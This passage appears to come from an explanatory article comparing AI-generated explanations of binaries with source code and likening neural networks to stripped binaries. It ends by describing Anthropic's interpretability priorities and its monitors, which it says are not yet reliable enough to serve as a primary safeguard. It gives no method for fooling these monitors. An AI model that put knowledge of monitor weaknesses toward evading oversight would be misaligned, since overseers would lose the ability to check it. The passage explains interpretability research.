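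An AI system could supply an explanation with each binary, including names for the functions and comments on what they do. This would be easier to read than pseudocode, but it would not replace source code. An auditor can confirm that source code matches the binary by rebuilding the binary from it. The same check wouldn't work for an explanation unless it were precise enough to compile into the same binary, which would make it source code. The auditor would therefore have to check the explanation claim by claim, as with an agent's report on someone else's program.

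### Neural networks and binaries

AI models are also programs that people struggle to read. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Anthropic researcher Chris Olah compared a trained neural network to a compiled binary. In his comparison, the network's parameters correspond to the binary, its architecture to the processor that runs it, and its internal activity to the program's memory. Researchers can inspect every number and run the network as often as they like, but like analysts with a stripped binary, they have to work out which parts act as variables and what those variables represent. The main difference is that the network never had source code. Its developers write the code that trains it, but training sets the parameters, and no programmer named or commented what the network learned. Interpretability researchers therefore have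 no original to check their results against, as someone testing a decompiler does. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team was shifting from full explanations of networks to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text was going better. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, although the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.
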